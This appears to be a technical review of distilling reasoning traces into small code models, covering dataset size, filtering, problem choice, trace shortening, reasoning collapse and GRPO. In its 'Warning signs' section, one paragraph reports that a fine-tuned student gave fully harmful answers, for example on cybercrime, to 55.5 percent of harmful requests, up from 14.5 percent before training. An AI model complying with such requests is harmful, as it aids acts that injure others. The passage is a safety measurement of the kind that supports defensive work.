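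Training on much smaller datasets can make a model worse. In *The Valley of Code Reasoning*, He, Shafique and colleagues (2025) assembled 30,000 examples using questions from the successor to OpenCodeReasoning, with DeepSeek-R1-0528 and KAT-V1-40B as teachers. They drew a random subset of 10,000 examples, and 1,000 from within that. They trained two short-answer models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on each of the three sets for five passes.

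After training on 1,000 examples, both models' LiveCodeBench scores were less than half what they had been before training. After 10,000, the scores were about 50 percent higher than before training. After 30,000, the Qwen model scored 26.4 percent, up from 12.6 percent before training, and the Llama model scored roughly twice what it had after 10,000. He et al. call this pattern a valley.

They also recorded how many answers ended within 32,000 tokens and how many began with the tag that opens a reasoning trace.

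| Training examples | Qwen: finished (%) | Qwen: opening tag (%) | Llama: finished (%) | Llama: opening tag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.4 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 7.8 |
| 10,000 | 35.1 | 35.0 | 34.6 | 35.0 |
| 30,000 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 70.8 | 70.7 |

The dip probably occurred because 1,000 examples were enough to disrupt the models' tendency to answer directly but too few to teach the new format. The Qwen student finished fewer than one answer in five, and unfinished answers often repeated the same phrases until they reached the limit. The Llama student finished more often at 1,000 examples than at 10,000, perhaps because it was still answering many problems directly.

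Even the best Qwen student left 42 percent of its answers unfinished. If it solved 26.4 percent of problems, about 45 percent of its finished answers were correct. Much of the possible improvement at that stage would therefore have come from finishing more answers. The finished answers probably came from easier problems, though, so a student that finished everything would score below 45 percent.

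The training settings may have deepened the dip. He and colleagues updated the model once per 128 examples at every dataset size, so five passes gave about 40 updates for 1,000 examples and about 1,170 for 30,000. Guha and colleagues used smaller batches, more passes and a lower learning rate for small datasets, because large batches would have given too few updates. A team with only 1,000 examples should try such settings before concluding that the data is the problem.

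The valley study covers two small models and no more than about 36,000 examples. Guha and colleagues tested larger training sets. Their 7-billion-parameter student scored 43.7 percent on LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to May 2024 after training on 100,000 examples, and 64.5 percent after 1.2 million, of which 250,000 were code. On newer problems, from June 2024 to January 2025, the fully trained student scored 51.7 percent, compared with 16.3 percent for the untrained model.

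Scores did not improve steadily with more data, and at about 100,000 examples they dipped slightly on all the code benchmarks tested. On LiveCodeBench, the whole dip came from easy problems, while results on medium and hard problems kept improving. Averages can therefore hide gains as well as losses, so a team should report scores by difficulty at each dataset size.

For a short-answer model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, about 10,000 examples seems to be the smallest training set that clearly helps, and several hundred thousand still bring gains. A pilot of 5,000 examples can help a team compare teachers, but it is close to the size where performance dips, so its scores may be a poor guide to the results of a full-size run.

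### Whether to discard programs that fail tests

Discarding failed programs raises the cost of each remaining trace. Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the extra cost was worthwhile, using the 445,618 examples whose questions came from CodeContests, a collection that includes tests. They ran up to 50 tests on each program, and about a third of the programs (151,251) passed. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student separately on all the examples, on those that passed, and on an equal number that failed.

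| Training set | Examples | LiveCodeBench (%) | CodeContests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Programs that passed | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Programs that failed | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

The student trained on failed programs scored 5.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench than the one trained on correct programs. The two scored almost the same on CodeContests.

The two sets also contained different problems, so this doesn't mean that wrong programs are better teaching material. Suppose a teacher gets 90 of 100 attempts right on easy problems and 20 of 100 on hard ones. Easy problems then account for 82 percent of the correct programs (90 of 110), and hard problems account for 89 percent of the wrong ones (80 of 90). Comparing the two sets would largely mean comparing easy problems with hard ones. Ahmad and colleagues found the same kind of imbalance in their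 data, where the failed programs came from harder questions.

The experiment is still useful to a team considering filtering, since an ordinary test filter would also remove hard problems along with bad programs. Here, filtering produced a dataset one-third the size and a student that scored 7 points lower.

In experiments by He and colleagues, models scored almost the same whether they were trained on correct or incorrect programs. They took examples from TACO, another collection with tests, and drew 6,000 programs that passed every test and 6,000 that failed at least one. They used each set to train the original Qwen model and, separately, the student that had already trained on 30,000 examples. The original model scored 18.5 percent with correct programs and 18.2 percent with incorrect ones, while the student scored 34.7 and 35.0 percent. These sets weren't matched for difficulty either,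 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness.

A student can plausibly still learn a good deal from a failed solution. Most of the training signal comes from the trace, and a trace that ends in a faulty program can still contain a correct restatement of the problem, a sensible algorithm and checks of small cases. In the valley study, a program also counted as incorrect even if it failed only one test.

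Guha and colleagues tried a wider range of filters. They generated 63,200 answers to code questions, applied each filter and drew 31,600 examples from what was left. They also trained one student on all 63,200. The scores below are averages over their three programming benchmarks.

| Filter | Examples | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 27.4 |
| Selection by Python code tag | 31,600 | 27.8 |
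| Agreement with the majority of answers | 31,600 | 26.6 |
| Check by a GPT model | 31,600 | 25.5 |
| Random half | 31,600 | 25.1 |

They concluded that no filter was worth using, because none clearly beat training on everything. For a team with a limited training budget, the random half is the better comparison, since it takes the same amount of training. Selecting answers by their Python tag scored 2.7 points higher than the random half and matched the full set with half the training. The teacher still had to generate all 63,200 answers before they could be filtered, so the savings were only in training. The Python tag filter selects for format; filtering for correctness with the GPT model gained only 0.4 points over the random half.

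Differences of this size are close to the noise between training runs. Guha and colleagues trained on questions from one source, a forum for very short programs, in two experiments, apparently using the same recipe. The student models' average code scores were 25.3 and 23.1 percent.

In another experiment, Guha and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a test for each Python answer and kept only the answers that passed. A student trained on 16,000 filtered examples scored 36.0 percent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 38.5 percent for one trained on 16,000 randomly chosen ones.

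Filtering for correctness appeared to help only the largest student. On an older dataset of about 114,000 examples in several subjects, removing answers that failed verification lowered the code average of a 7-billion-parameter student from 24.2 to 21.8 percent but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter student from 43.8 to 45.8 percent. Larger students may copy details closely enough for mistakes to matter, but one pair of runs at each size is weak evidence.

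A cleaner test would train one student on passing solutions and another on failing solutions to the same problems. None of these experiments did that. Until one does, the sensible default for a small student is to run the format and syntax checks, keep solutions that fail the tests, and record which ones failed so that the team can drop them later without paying for new traces.

### Which problems to use

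The choice of problems had a much larger effect than any filter on answers. Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of code questions by training a student on 31,600 examples from each, with all answers written by DeepSeek-R1. The students' average code scores ranged from 27.5 percent with questions from OpenCodeReasoning to 2.2 percent with a set of synthetic questions. Questions based on real software-engineering problems gave a score of 10.7 percent.

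Their benchmarks consist of contest problems, which gave training on contest questions a built-in advantage. The results therefore don't show that contest problems are best for training a model to help with everyday software work. The lowest scores may also reflect badly formatted answers, as with the students of Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

Combining more question sources did not help. In the conference version of the work, *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) report a code average of 27.3 percent for a mixture of the two best sources and 20.8 percent for a mixture of 16. The dataset stayed the same size, so each added source replaced some questions from better sources.

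Studies seem at first to disagree about whether harder problems make better training data. He et al. divided the TACO questions by their difficulty labels and trained student models on 4,000 examples from each group. The students improved more with easy and medium questions than with hard ones. Ahmad et al. got better results with the set that contained more hard problems. Guha et al. had GPT-4o-mini rate the difficulty of each question and kept the hardest, which made little difference to code scores. The table lists the results by dataset size. Scores are comparable only within a row.

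| Experiment | Student | Examples | Easier or random problems (%) | Harder problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 7 billion, untrained | 4,000 | 17.9 | 13.7 |
| He and colleagues | 7 billion, after 30,000 examples | 4,000 more | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Guha and colleagues | 7 billion | 31,600 | 28.6 | 27.7 |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 14 billion | 151,251 | 47.0 | 52.3 |

Easy problems worked clearly better with a few thousand examples and a small student. With 31,600 examples, the difference was within the noise. With 151,251 examples and a student twice the size, the harder set worked better. A small student may need to see many problems it can follow before hard ones become useful. This would fit the finding by Li and colleagues that students with 3 billion parameters or fewer learned more from short traces, since hard problems require longer traces.

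The advantage of training on easy problems does not seem to come from format. In the valley study, students trained on hard problems finished their answers and used the opening tag as often as those trained on easy ones, but they solved fewer problems.

This pattern is only suggestive, however. The last row compares failed programs with correct ones, so it mixes difficulty with correctness, and the three groups each measured difficulty differently. Student size and dataset size also increase together in the table, so their effects can't be separated. The choice of problems doesn't explain all the gains in the second row either. That student scored 26.4 percent before training on the extra 4,000 examples, and even the hard set raised its score by 3 points. Five more passes of training may account for part of the improvement.

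A team training a student of about 7 billion parameters on fewer than 10,000 examples should start with easy and medium problems. With 100,000 or more examples, it should make sure that hard problems remain after filtering. Ahmad and colleagues had to generate extra solutions for hard problems because the teacher solved them much less often.

### Verifying new problems as well as solutions

The main evidence for verification comes from *rStar-Coder* (2025), a project led by Microsoft Research Asia. Its student models scored 57.3 percent on LiveCodeBench with 7 billion parameters and 62.5 percent with 14 billion. The corresponding models from Ahmad and colleagues had scored 51.3 and 59.4 percent on problems from the same months, despite training on more examples (736,712 compared with 580,000).

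The Microsoft team started with 37,754 contest problems with reference solutions. They gave GPT-4o each problem and its solution, and prompted it to identify the skills involved and write new problems that needed similar skills. This produced about 1.57 million candidates. Many may have been unsolvable, and none had tests or a known solution.

To create tests, GPT-4o wrote two short functions for each problem. One generated inputs of a chosen size, from a single item to 100,000, and the other checked that the inputs obeyed the rules in the problem statement. Large inputs matter because a slow program can pass every small test. When GPT-4o wrote inputs directly, none was larger than about 1,000.

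To find the correct outputs, the team had QwQ-32B write 16 solutions to each new problem and ran them all on at least 50 inputs. If at least 60 percent of the solutions gave the same outputs on every input, the team accepted those outputs and the solutions that produced them. For problems based on the harder Codeforces questions, the threshold was 40 percent. The reasoning is that correct programs must agree, while wrong ones usually fail in different ways. This can fail when many solutions share a misreading of the problem.

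The team tested the method on 3,150 inputs from 64 problems with known solutions, and 96.8 percent of the outputs were correct. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly, only 12.7 percent were correct. Errors like these may explain why tests written by GPT-4o-mini were such a poor filter for Guha and colleagues, because a wrong test rejects correct programs.

About a quarter of the candidates, 380,560, remained. The team kept only the fastest accepted solution for each of these and added verified solutions to the original problems. The final dataset covers 418,000 problems.

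*rStar-Coder*'s high scores do not show that correct solutions were responsible. It used a different teacher from Ahmad and colleagues, started from Qwen models specialised in code and trained for six passes instead of three. It also has no experiment comparing verified with unverified solutions. When QwQ-32B failed every attempt at an original problem, the team kept all its solutions for their reasoning.

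The closest thing to a direct test compared two datasets built from the same 150,000 synthetic problems. The test inputs came from the functions in one and directly from GPT-4o in the other, and the team applied the same agreement check to both. The student models trained on them scored 44.6 and 42.9 percent, respectively. Better tests may have helped a little, but the difference is small and comes from a single run of each.

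Judging by other figures from the project, verifying solutions to existing problems seems to add little. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.7 percent when trained only on about 200,000 mostly verified examples from the original problems. In separate runs on the same problems, the team used a fixed number of solutions per problem.

| Training data | Examples | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
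| Original problems, 1 solution each | 37,700 | 40.8 |
| Original problems, 8 solutions each | 302,000 | 51.1 |
| Original problems, 16 solutions each | 603,000 | 54.7 |
| Full dataset, 418,000 problems | 580,000 | 57.3 |

The third row has exactly 16 times as many examples as problems, so these sets probably included solutions that failed. A line between the first two rows, on a logarithmic scale, gives about 49 percent for 200,000 examples, almost the same as the mostly verified set's 49.7.

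Verification is clearly useful when a model writes the problems. Without it, the team could not have told which of the 1.57 million candidates were solvable, and a student model would have trained on many questions with no right answer. The experiments that found no gain from filtering tested only the removal of wrong solutions to sound problems, not the removal of broken problems.

Producing new problems this way is expensive. Sixteen attempts at each candidate problem would produce about 25 million traces, or 66 for each synthetic example in the final dataset, and would cost about $250,000 at an illustrative price of one cent per trace. At the same price, sixteen solutions to each original problem would cost about $6,000, and the student trained on them scored only 2.6 points lower on LiveCodeBench. The larger set of problems helped more on the harder 2025 USA Computing Olympiad, raising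 the score from 10.4 to 16.2 percent, but that test has only 12 problems.

Guha and colleagues also found that collecting several answers to each question is a cheap way to enlarge a dataset. With the total fixed at 31,600 examples, 16 answers per code question gave an average code score of 25.9 percent, compared with 26.5 percent for one answer per question. They used 16 answers per question in their final dataset. Most teams can save money by collecting existing problems first, then gathering up to 16 solutions to each, and paying for new problems only if the score is still rising.

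### Warning signs

A student may be unable to complete an answer by itself even when its training loss is falling. A team should take three simple measurements at every checkpoint, since they can reveal problems early.

Missing reasoning tags are the easiest problem to detect. If the student seldom opens its answer with the tag, it hasn't yet learned when to reason. In the valley study, 57 to 71 percent of answers had the tag after 30,000 examples, so a low rate early in training is normal, but a rate that stops rising is more worrying. The team should check that every training example has the tags in the right place and that the test prompt matches the training format. It could also insert the opening tag, as Ahmad and colleagues did with the teacher, but a student that omits the opening tag may also fail to close the trace.

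Unfinished answers are a sign that the student has learned to write long answers but not to end them. A student that is still making progress when it reaches the token limit needs a higher limit, while one that is repeating itself needs more or better training. Ahmad and colleagues saw no substantial gain on hard problems when they raised the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

The third sign is a score below the untrained model's. After a small run, this may be the dip that He and colleagues found. If few answers finish, the team should try more examples or more updates before replacing the teacher. If most answers finish but the programs are wrong, format is unlikely to be the problem, and the team should check the questions and solutions.

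A model's coding scores can also rise while it becomes less safe. Guha and colleagues gave their student models 400 requests for help with harmful acts, such as cybercrime. The untrained Qwen model gave fully harmful answers to 14.5 percent of them, compared with 55.5 percent for the student trained on 1.2 million reasoning examples. The training data had no safety examples, so a team that plans to release its model should add some and repeat this test after training.

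## Shortening the reasoning before training on it

Long traces make training more expensive. They also make the student more expensive to run, because it learns to write answers of similar length. Shortening the traces before training could reduce both costs. It doesn't reduce the cost of generating traces with the teacher, because the team needs the full traces before it can shorten them.

A third walk through the same small example can be cut from a reasoning trace with little loss. Wrong first ideas also add nothing to the final program, but cutting all of them leaves the student model with no examples from which to learn to catch its own mistakes.

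In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a reasoning trace can be cut before the student model trained on it becomes less accurate. Accuracy stayed at 90 percent or more of its original level over a wide range of cuts, then fell sharply. In mathematics it fell after smaller cuts than on general questions, because one missing quantity can make every later step wrong. About 30 percent of the steps in their long traces were second thoughts such as "let me check", but deleting those worked no better than deleting other steps. The repetition seems to be spread through the whole trace rather than confined to one kind of sentence.

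### Rewriting 283,000 traces

In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) measured the savings from shortening and how much it reduces accuracy. Two open-weight teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, answered questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. The researchers kept only correct answers, about 283,000 from each teacher. Two short-answer models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, then rewrote every trace using one general prompt that asked for a shorter version with the essential steps. The rewrites averaged 8.6 to 21.0 percent of the original length in characters. Ministral cut more than Llama, and Qwen's traces shrank more than those of gpt-oss, which were originally about half as long.

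They trained four students on full traces, on each of the two sets of rewrites, and on answers alone, in 48 runs of one pass over the data. Some runs updated all the parameters, and others updated only a small added set. The table shows the runs that updated all the parameters. Cells with three figures list full traces, Llama's rewrites and Ministral's rewrites, in that order. The last column compares full traces with Llama's rewrites.

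| Teacher | Student | Accuracy (%) | Training time (hours) | Average output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 53.2 / 48.1 / 50.0 | 1.1 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 2,813 / 2,097 |
| Qwen3.5 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 71.5 / 66.5 / 65.2 | 3.1 / 0.9 / 0.6 | 2,622 / 232 |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 86.6 / 83.4 / 81.7 | 3.3 / 1.0 / 0.8 | 1,814 / 223 |
| Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss, 20 billion | 81.5 / 76.9 / 75.4 | 3.1 / 0.6 / 0.5 | 2,261 / 323 |
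| gpt-oss | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 57.7 / 51.9 / 51.6 | 0.5 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 1,428 / 292 |
| gpt-oss | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 75.4 / 66.9 / 67.1 | 1.5 / 0.7 / 0.6 | 1,237 / 193 |
| gpt-oss | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 86.6 / 83.0 / 81.7 | 1.7 / 0.8 / 0.7 | 924 / 192 |
| gpt-oss | gpt-oss, 20 billion | 84.4 / 77.6 / 76.7 | 1.6 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 958 / 253 |

Full traces gave the highest accuracy in all of these runs, by 3.2 to 8.5 points. Training on shortened traces took between a seventh and a half of the time, and most students trained on them wrote between an eleventh and a quarter as much. The exception was the smallest student trained on Llama's rewrites of the Qwen traces, which usually answered briefly but reached the limit of 8,192 tokens in 23 percent of its answers.

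In the table, every student did at least as well on the full gpt-oss traces as on the full Qwen traces, while training on about half as many tokens and producing about half as much output. The teachers' traces differ in more than length, so brevity may not be the reason, but a team should try a concise teacher, which may be cheaper, before paying to shorten a wordy teacher's traces.

An AI judge rated 98 percent of the rewrites as faithful to the original trace, so the lost accuracy probably comes much more from what the rewrites left out than from errors they introduced.

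### Rewriting compared with cutting off the end

Griot and colleagues also tried keeping only the beginning of each Qwen trace, cut to the length of Ministral's rewrite, with the correct answer attached. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter student with all parameters updated.

| Training text | Tokens (millions) | Training time (hours) | Overall accuracy (%) | Mathematics (%) | Average output (tokens) |
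|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 635 | 3.3 | 86.6 | 95.4 | 1,814 |
| Llama rewrites | 102 | 1.0 | 83.4 | 92.1 | 223 |
| Ministral rewrites | 74 | 0.8 | 81.7 | 89.5 | 232 |
| Beginnings of traces | 74 | 0.4 | 83.0 | 61.5 | 370 |
| Answers only | 24 | 0.2 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 8,188 |

Students trained on reasoning with the end cut off scored 28 points lower in mathematics than those trained on Ministral's rewrites, and the gap was 42 points for the 20-billion-parameter student. The two methods look equally good on overall accuracy because most of the other questions were multiple choice, which a student can often answer from memory.

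Rewriting lowered mathematics scores by 3 to 7 points for the two largest students trained on Qwen's traces. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student's score rose from 67.1 to 70.2 percent with Llama's rewrites. When trained on the full traces, it had run out of tokens on 6 percent of all questions, and Griot and colleagues attribute the improvement to finishing more answers. When trained on the shorter gpt-oss traces, it ran out less often, and rewriting lowered its mathematics score by 10 points.

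Neither the training data nor the tests included programming. The mathematics column is a better guide to code than the multiple-choice results, because a program, like a calculation, has to be worked out and one mistake can ruin it. However, most of the mathematics questions are school-level word problems, which are far easier than programming contest problems.

### Shortening traces for code

*Pruning the Unsurprising* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did test shortened reasoning on code. Its method, ASAP, shortens DeepSeek-R1's traces for Codeforces problems in two stages. A language model first writes a direct explanation of the known solution, then uses it as a guide to delete digressions from the original trace without rewording the rest. A text-matching check rejects any version with steps that were not in the original.

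The next stage scores each remaining step by the surprisal of its first token, −log p, where p is the probability a model assigned to that token. A step with a predictable first token probably continues the previous reasoning rather than introducing a new idea, so the method deletes the lowest-scoring steps first until the trace fits a token budget.

The student was DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which could already reason. The table compares ASAP with two methods that delete individual tokens and with SPIRIT, which deletes whole steps. The scores are for 268 LiveCodeBench problems, with outputs limited to 10,000 tokens.

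| Training traces | Tokens per training example | LiveCodeBench (%) | Average output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 25.4 | 8,336 |
| Full traces | 13,023 | 31.0 | 8,289 |
| Token deletion (LLMLingua-2) | 6,919 | 22.8 | 8,474 |
| Token deletion (TokenSkip) | 9,813 | 20.1 | 8,400 |
| Step deletion (SPIRIT) | 6,082 | 33.6 | 7,892 |
| Step deletion (ASAP) | 3,178 | 36.2 | 6,035 |

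Here the shortest traces produced the best student, and training took 61 percent less time per step. Deleting single tokens left the student worse than before training, probably because a trace about code stops making sense when a variable name disappears. Lyu and colleagues, who left code to future work, saw a similar collapse in mathematics when token deletion removed numbers and operators. They found that the scoring method mattered little when they deleted whole steps, and that light trimming was safer than merging steps into new sentences.

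The gain over full traces is probably due in large part to the output limit. The full traces averaged 13,000 tokens, so the student trained on them learned to write answers longer than the test allowed. Zeng and colleagues varied the limit from 2,000 to 12,000 tokens and ASAP led at every limit they tested, but even 12,000 tokens is less than the average full trace. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the student trained on full traces might catch up or move ahead. Each student also comes from a single training run, and the 5-point gain amounts to 14 problems.

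ASAP removed 76 percent of the training tokens, but the student's output fell by only 27 percent. A second student, based on Llama, wrote 49 percent less. The 10,000-token output limit hides part of the change, since an answer that would have run to 20,000 tokens counts as 10,000. The students' existing tendency to reason at length may explain the rest. Lyu and colleagues found that students trained on shortened versions of long traces stayed wordier than their training examples, while students trained on traces that were short to begin with did not. The students in *Compress-Distill* matched the shorter length closely, perhaps because they saw far more examples and most of them did not already tend to reason at length. A team should therefore measure the length of its student's output rather than infer it from the training set.

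Other methods leave the teacher's traces unchanged and train a reasoning model to prefer its own shorter ones. In *SEER*, Huang and Liu (2025) sample several attempts at each coding problem and fine-tune the model on concise correct ones. A team that already has several teacher solutions per problem could make a similar selection at almost no cost. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) trains a model's preference about when to stop reasoning, using only mathematics problems. On the short Python problems of MBPP, the model wrote 36 percent fewer tokens with the same accuracy, and it also improved on LiveCodeBench. Learning to stop earlier on mathematics problems seems to carry over to code.

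### What the saving is worth

Suppose a team has 100,000 traces of 10,000 tokens, each followed by a 400-token program, and cuts the traces to 15 percent of their length. It trains a 7-billion-parameter student for three passes.

| | Full traces | Shortened traces |
|---|---|---|
| Trace tokens per pass | 1,000 million | 150 million |
| Trace and program tokens per pass | 1,040 million | 190 million |
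| Tokens over three passes | 3,120 million | 570 million |
| Approximate GPU-hours | 330 | 100 |

The GPU-hours are calculated from the training times that Zeng and colleagues report. On one Nvidia H20 processor, those times work out to about 9.4 million tokens an hour for full traces and 5.8 million for short ones. At $2 per GPU-hour, the team saves about $470.

The model that shortens the traces reads a billion tokens and writes 150 million. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2026) quotes a hosting price for the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 of 39 cents per million tokens read and 97 cents per million written. At that price, shortening costs about $535, more than it saves in training. *Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns* (2026) cut the cost of rewriting by a median of 91 percent by sharing decisions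 about similar phrases across traces, with a median accuracy loss of 1.2 points.

So the money is mostly in later use. If the student's output shrinks as much as its training traces, each request takes 8,500 fewer tokens. At 25 cents per million, the price that Faisal and colleagues quote for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, that saves s = 0.21 cents per request. Let F be the cost of an extra wrong answer. The loss of accuracy that cancels the saving is

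$$\delta = \frac{s}{F}$$

If each failure means a 5-cent call to a stronger model, the break-even loss of accuracy is about 4 percentage points. In *Compress-Distill*, Llama's rewrites, at a similar 14 percent of the original length, lowered the 9-billion-parameter student's accuracy by 3.2 points, so shortening would save slightly more than it costs. If the student's output falls by only 27 percent, as in ASAP's main test, the break-even loss drops to 1.4 points. If each failure instead takes a minute of a developer's time at $60 an hour, the break-even loss is at most 0.2 points, so almost any loss of accuracy would cost more than shortening saves.

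Shorter reasoning looks far better when measured by tokens per correct answer. A student that solves half its problems with 10,400 tokens each uses 20,800 tokens per correct answer. A student that writes 1,900 tokens per problem would match that by solving only 9 percent. This comparison is fair only if tests catch every failure and the team can keep retrying, and retries help little on problems the student can't solve at all.

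### Training on answers alone

The most extreme way to shorten the trace is to remove it. In *Compress-Distill*, this option used the fewest resources but was the least reliable. With all parameters updated, the 9-billion-parameter student reached the token limit on 99.9 percent of questions, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama student wrote two tokens per answer and scored 18 percent.

A team can end up in this position by accident if it takes a student that reasons well and fine-tunes it on the company's own code, which has no traces. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) studied what happens to the reasoning by fine-tuning four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all of them reasoning models, on 2,674 chemistry questions with explained answers but no separate trace. They then tested each model on 256 questions each from chemistry, school mathematics and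 short Python problems.

Their main measure is the valid reasoning rate, the share of answers with a complete, non-empty reasoning trace. They sort the rest into empty, missing and unfinished traces. They also calculate pass@1 for only the answers with valid reasoning. If that score holds steady while the valid reasoning rate falls, the model can still reason well but does so less often. None of these measures shows whether the reasoning is correct.

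Accuracy alone may not reveal a loss of valid reasoning. Qwen3-8B's chemistry score rose from 29 to 54 percent while its valid reasoning rate fell from 73 percent to zero. The table gives valid reasoning rates on the other two subjects, where any change is a side effect. "Answers only" means ordinary fine-tuning in each model's default format.

| Model | Test | Before (%) | Answers only (%) | Empty trace masked (%) | Teacher-written reasoning (%) |
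|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 98.4 | 60.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | code | 93.8 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 92.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | mathematics | 99.6 | 44.9 | 69.3 | 21.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | code | 99.2 | 97.3 | 96.9 | 97.7 |
| DeepSeek's Llama student, 8 billion | mathematics | 93.8 | 58.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek's Llama student, 8 billion | code | 91.4 | 68.6 | 91.6 | 97.1 |
| Nemotron-7B | mathematics | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
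| Nemotron-7B | code | 89.8 | 88.5 | 89.5 | 87.5 |

Training on chemistry mostly left reasoning about code intact. The exception was DeepSeek's Llama student, whose pass@1 on code also fell, from 66.8 to 58.4 percent. Reasoning about code is at greater risk when the new examples are also code. In a smaller test with one run per setting, Twist and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,674 programming examples without traces, and the clearest collapse was on the Python problems.

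Masking is the remedy that requires the fewest resources. The team puts an empty trace in each example but leaves its tokens out of the loss, so training no longer rewards the model for skipping its reasoning. A variant that computes the loss only on the final response worked about as well overall. Neither method needs a teacher or extra data. Changing the format alone can also help, but the best format depends on the model. On mathematics, Qwen3-8B kept 96 percent valid reasoning when the examples had no trace markers, compared with 60 percent when they had empty ones. On code, DeepSeek's Llama student kept 93 percent with empty markers, compared with 69 percent without markers.

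The more expensive remedy was to have GPT-5-mini write a short account of the reasoning behind each answer. This worked well for most of the models but badly for Olmo, which left 78 percent of its mathematics traces unfinished. None of these unfinished traces had reached the token limit, so raising the limit would not have helped.

A model can keep writing valid traces and still lose accuracy. With masking, DeepSeek's Llama student wrote a valid trace for every mathematics question, but its accuracy fell from 86 to 72 percent. A team that adds examples without traces should mask the empty traces, then check both the valid reasoning rate and pass@1 on its own kind of task.

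### Turning traces into advice

A team can also use traces without training on them. Faisal and colleagues turned lessons from a small model's reasoning into short advice and added it to every prompt. The small model writes the traces, and a stronger model acts as the teacher by reading them.

The small model attempts each problem once with reasoning on and once with it off. The method keeps the problems on which only one attempt succeeded. GPT-5.4-mini then reads both answers and the reasoning trace, and explains why reasoning helped or hurt. GPT-5.4 merges the explanations into three candidate prompts, and the method tests them on a separate set of problems to choose one. The chosen advice, such as to keep track of changing values or check edge cases, adds about 56 tokens on average.

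The researchers tested the advice on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems that were not used to write it. The last column compares the output with the same model's output when it reasons in full.

| Model, reasoning off | Original prompt (%) | With advice (%) | Output tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 39.6 | 41.9 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6 | 45.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 52.5 | 56.9 | 44.8 |
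| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.7 | 68.5 | 39.8 |

All four models improved, though the 2.3-point gain for Qwen3-4B could be due to chance. Some of the benefit seems to come from brief reasoning in the answer, since outputs were usually a little longer than with the original prompt.

Advice provides only part of the benefit of full reasoning. Averaged over LiveCodeBench and three tasks about predicting program behaviour, the Qwen models scored 16.8 points higher with full reasoning than with advice, even though their reasoning was capped at 8,192 tokens. For the Gemma models, the difference was only 1.3 points.

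The reasoning traces contributed modestly. When the teacher saw only the answers, its advice was 2.9 points less effective on average across the four tasks. On LiveCodeBench, advice written for one model also helped the others, by 2.7 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for advice written for the model itself.

Calls to the teacher cost $41.93 for all four models and four tasks, and the experiments also required about 122,000 runs of the small models. Advice is cheap enough to try before any training. A team whose model behaves like Gemma may find that advice closes most of the gap, and a team whose model behaves like Qwen will know how large a gap training has to close.

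## Adding reinforcement learning, and adding up the training bill

After supervised fine-tuning, many teams train the student model with reinforcement learning, using test results on its own code as the reward. This second stage can cost several times as much as the fine-tuning, and the gain varies widely between benchmarks.

### How one update works

Many projects use a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a variant that several code projects have adopted. Each update has four steps.

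1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, often 16, each with its own trace and program.
2. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in the other attempts less probable. The updated model then writes new attempts.

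Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one.

Training changes the model's parameters θ to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}|o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}})\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

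where

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{p_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x,\,o_{i,<t})}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid x,\,o_{i,<t})},\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_K)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_K)}$$

- x is the problem and K is the number of attempts in the group.
- oᵢ is the whole of attempt i, |oᵢ| is its length in tokens, oᵢ,ₜ is its token number t, and oᵢ,<ₜ is everything before that token.
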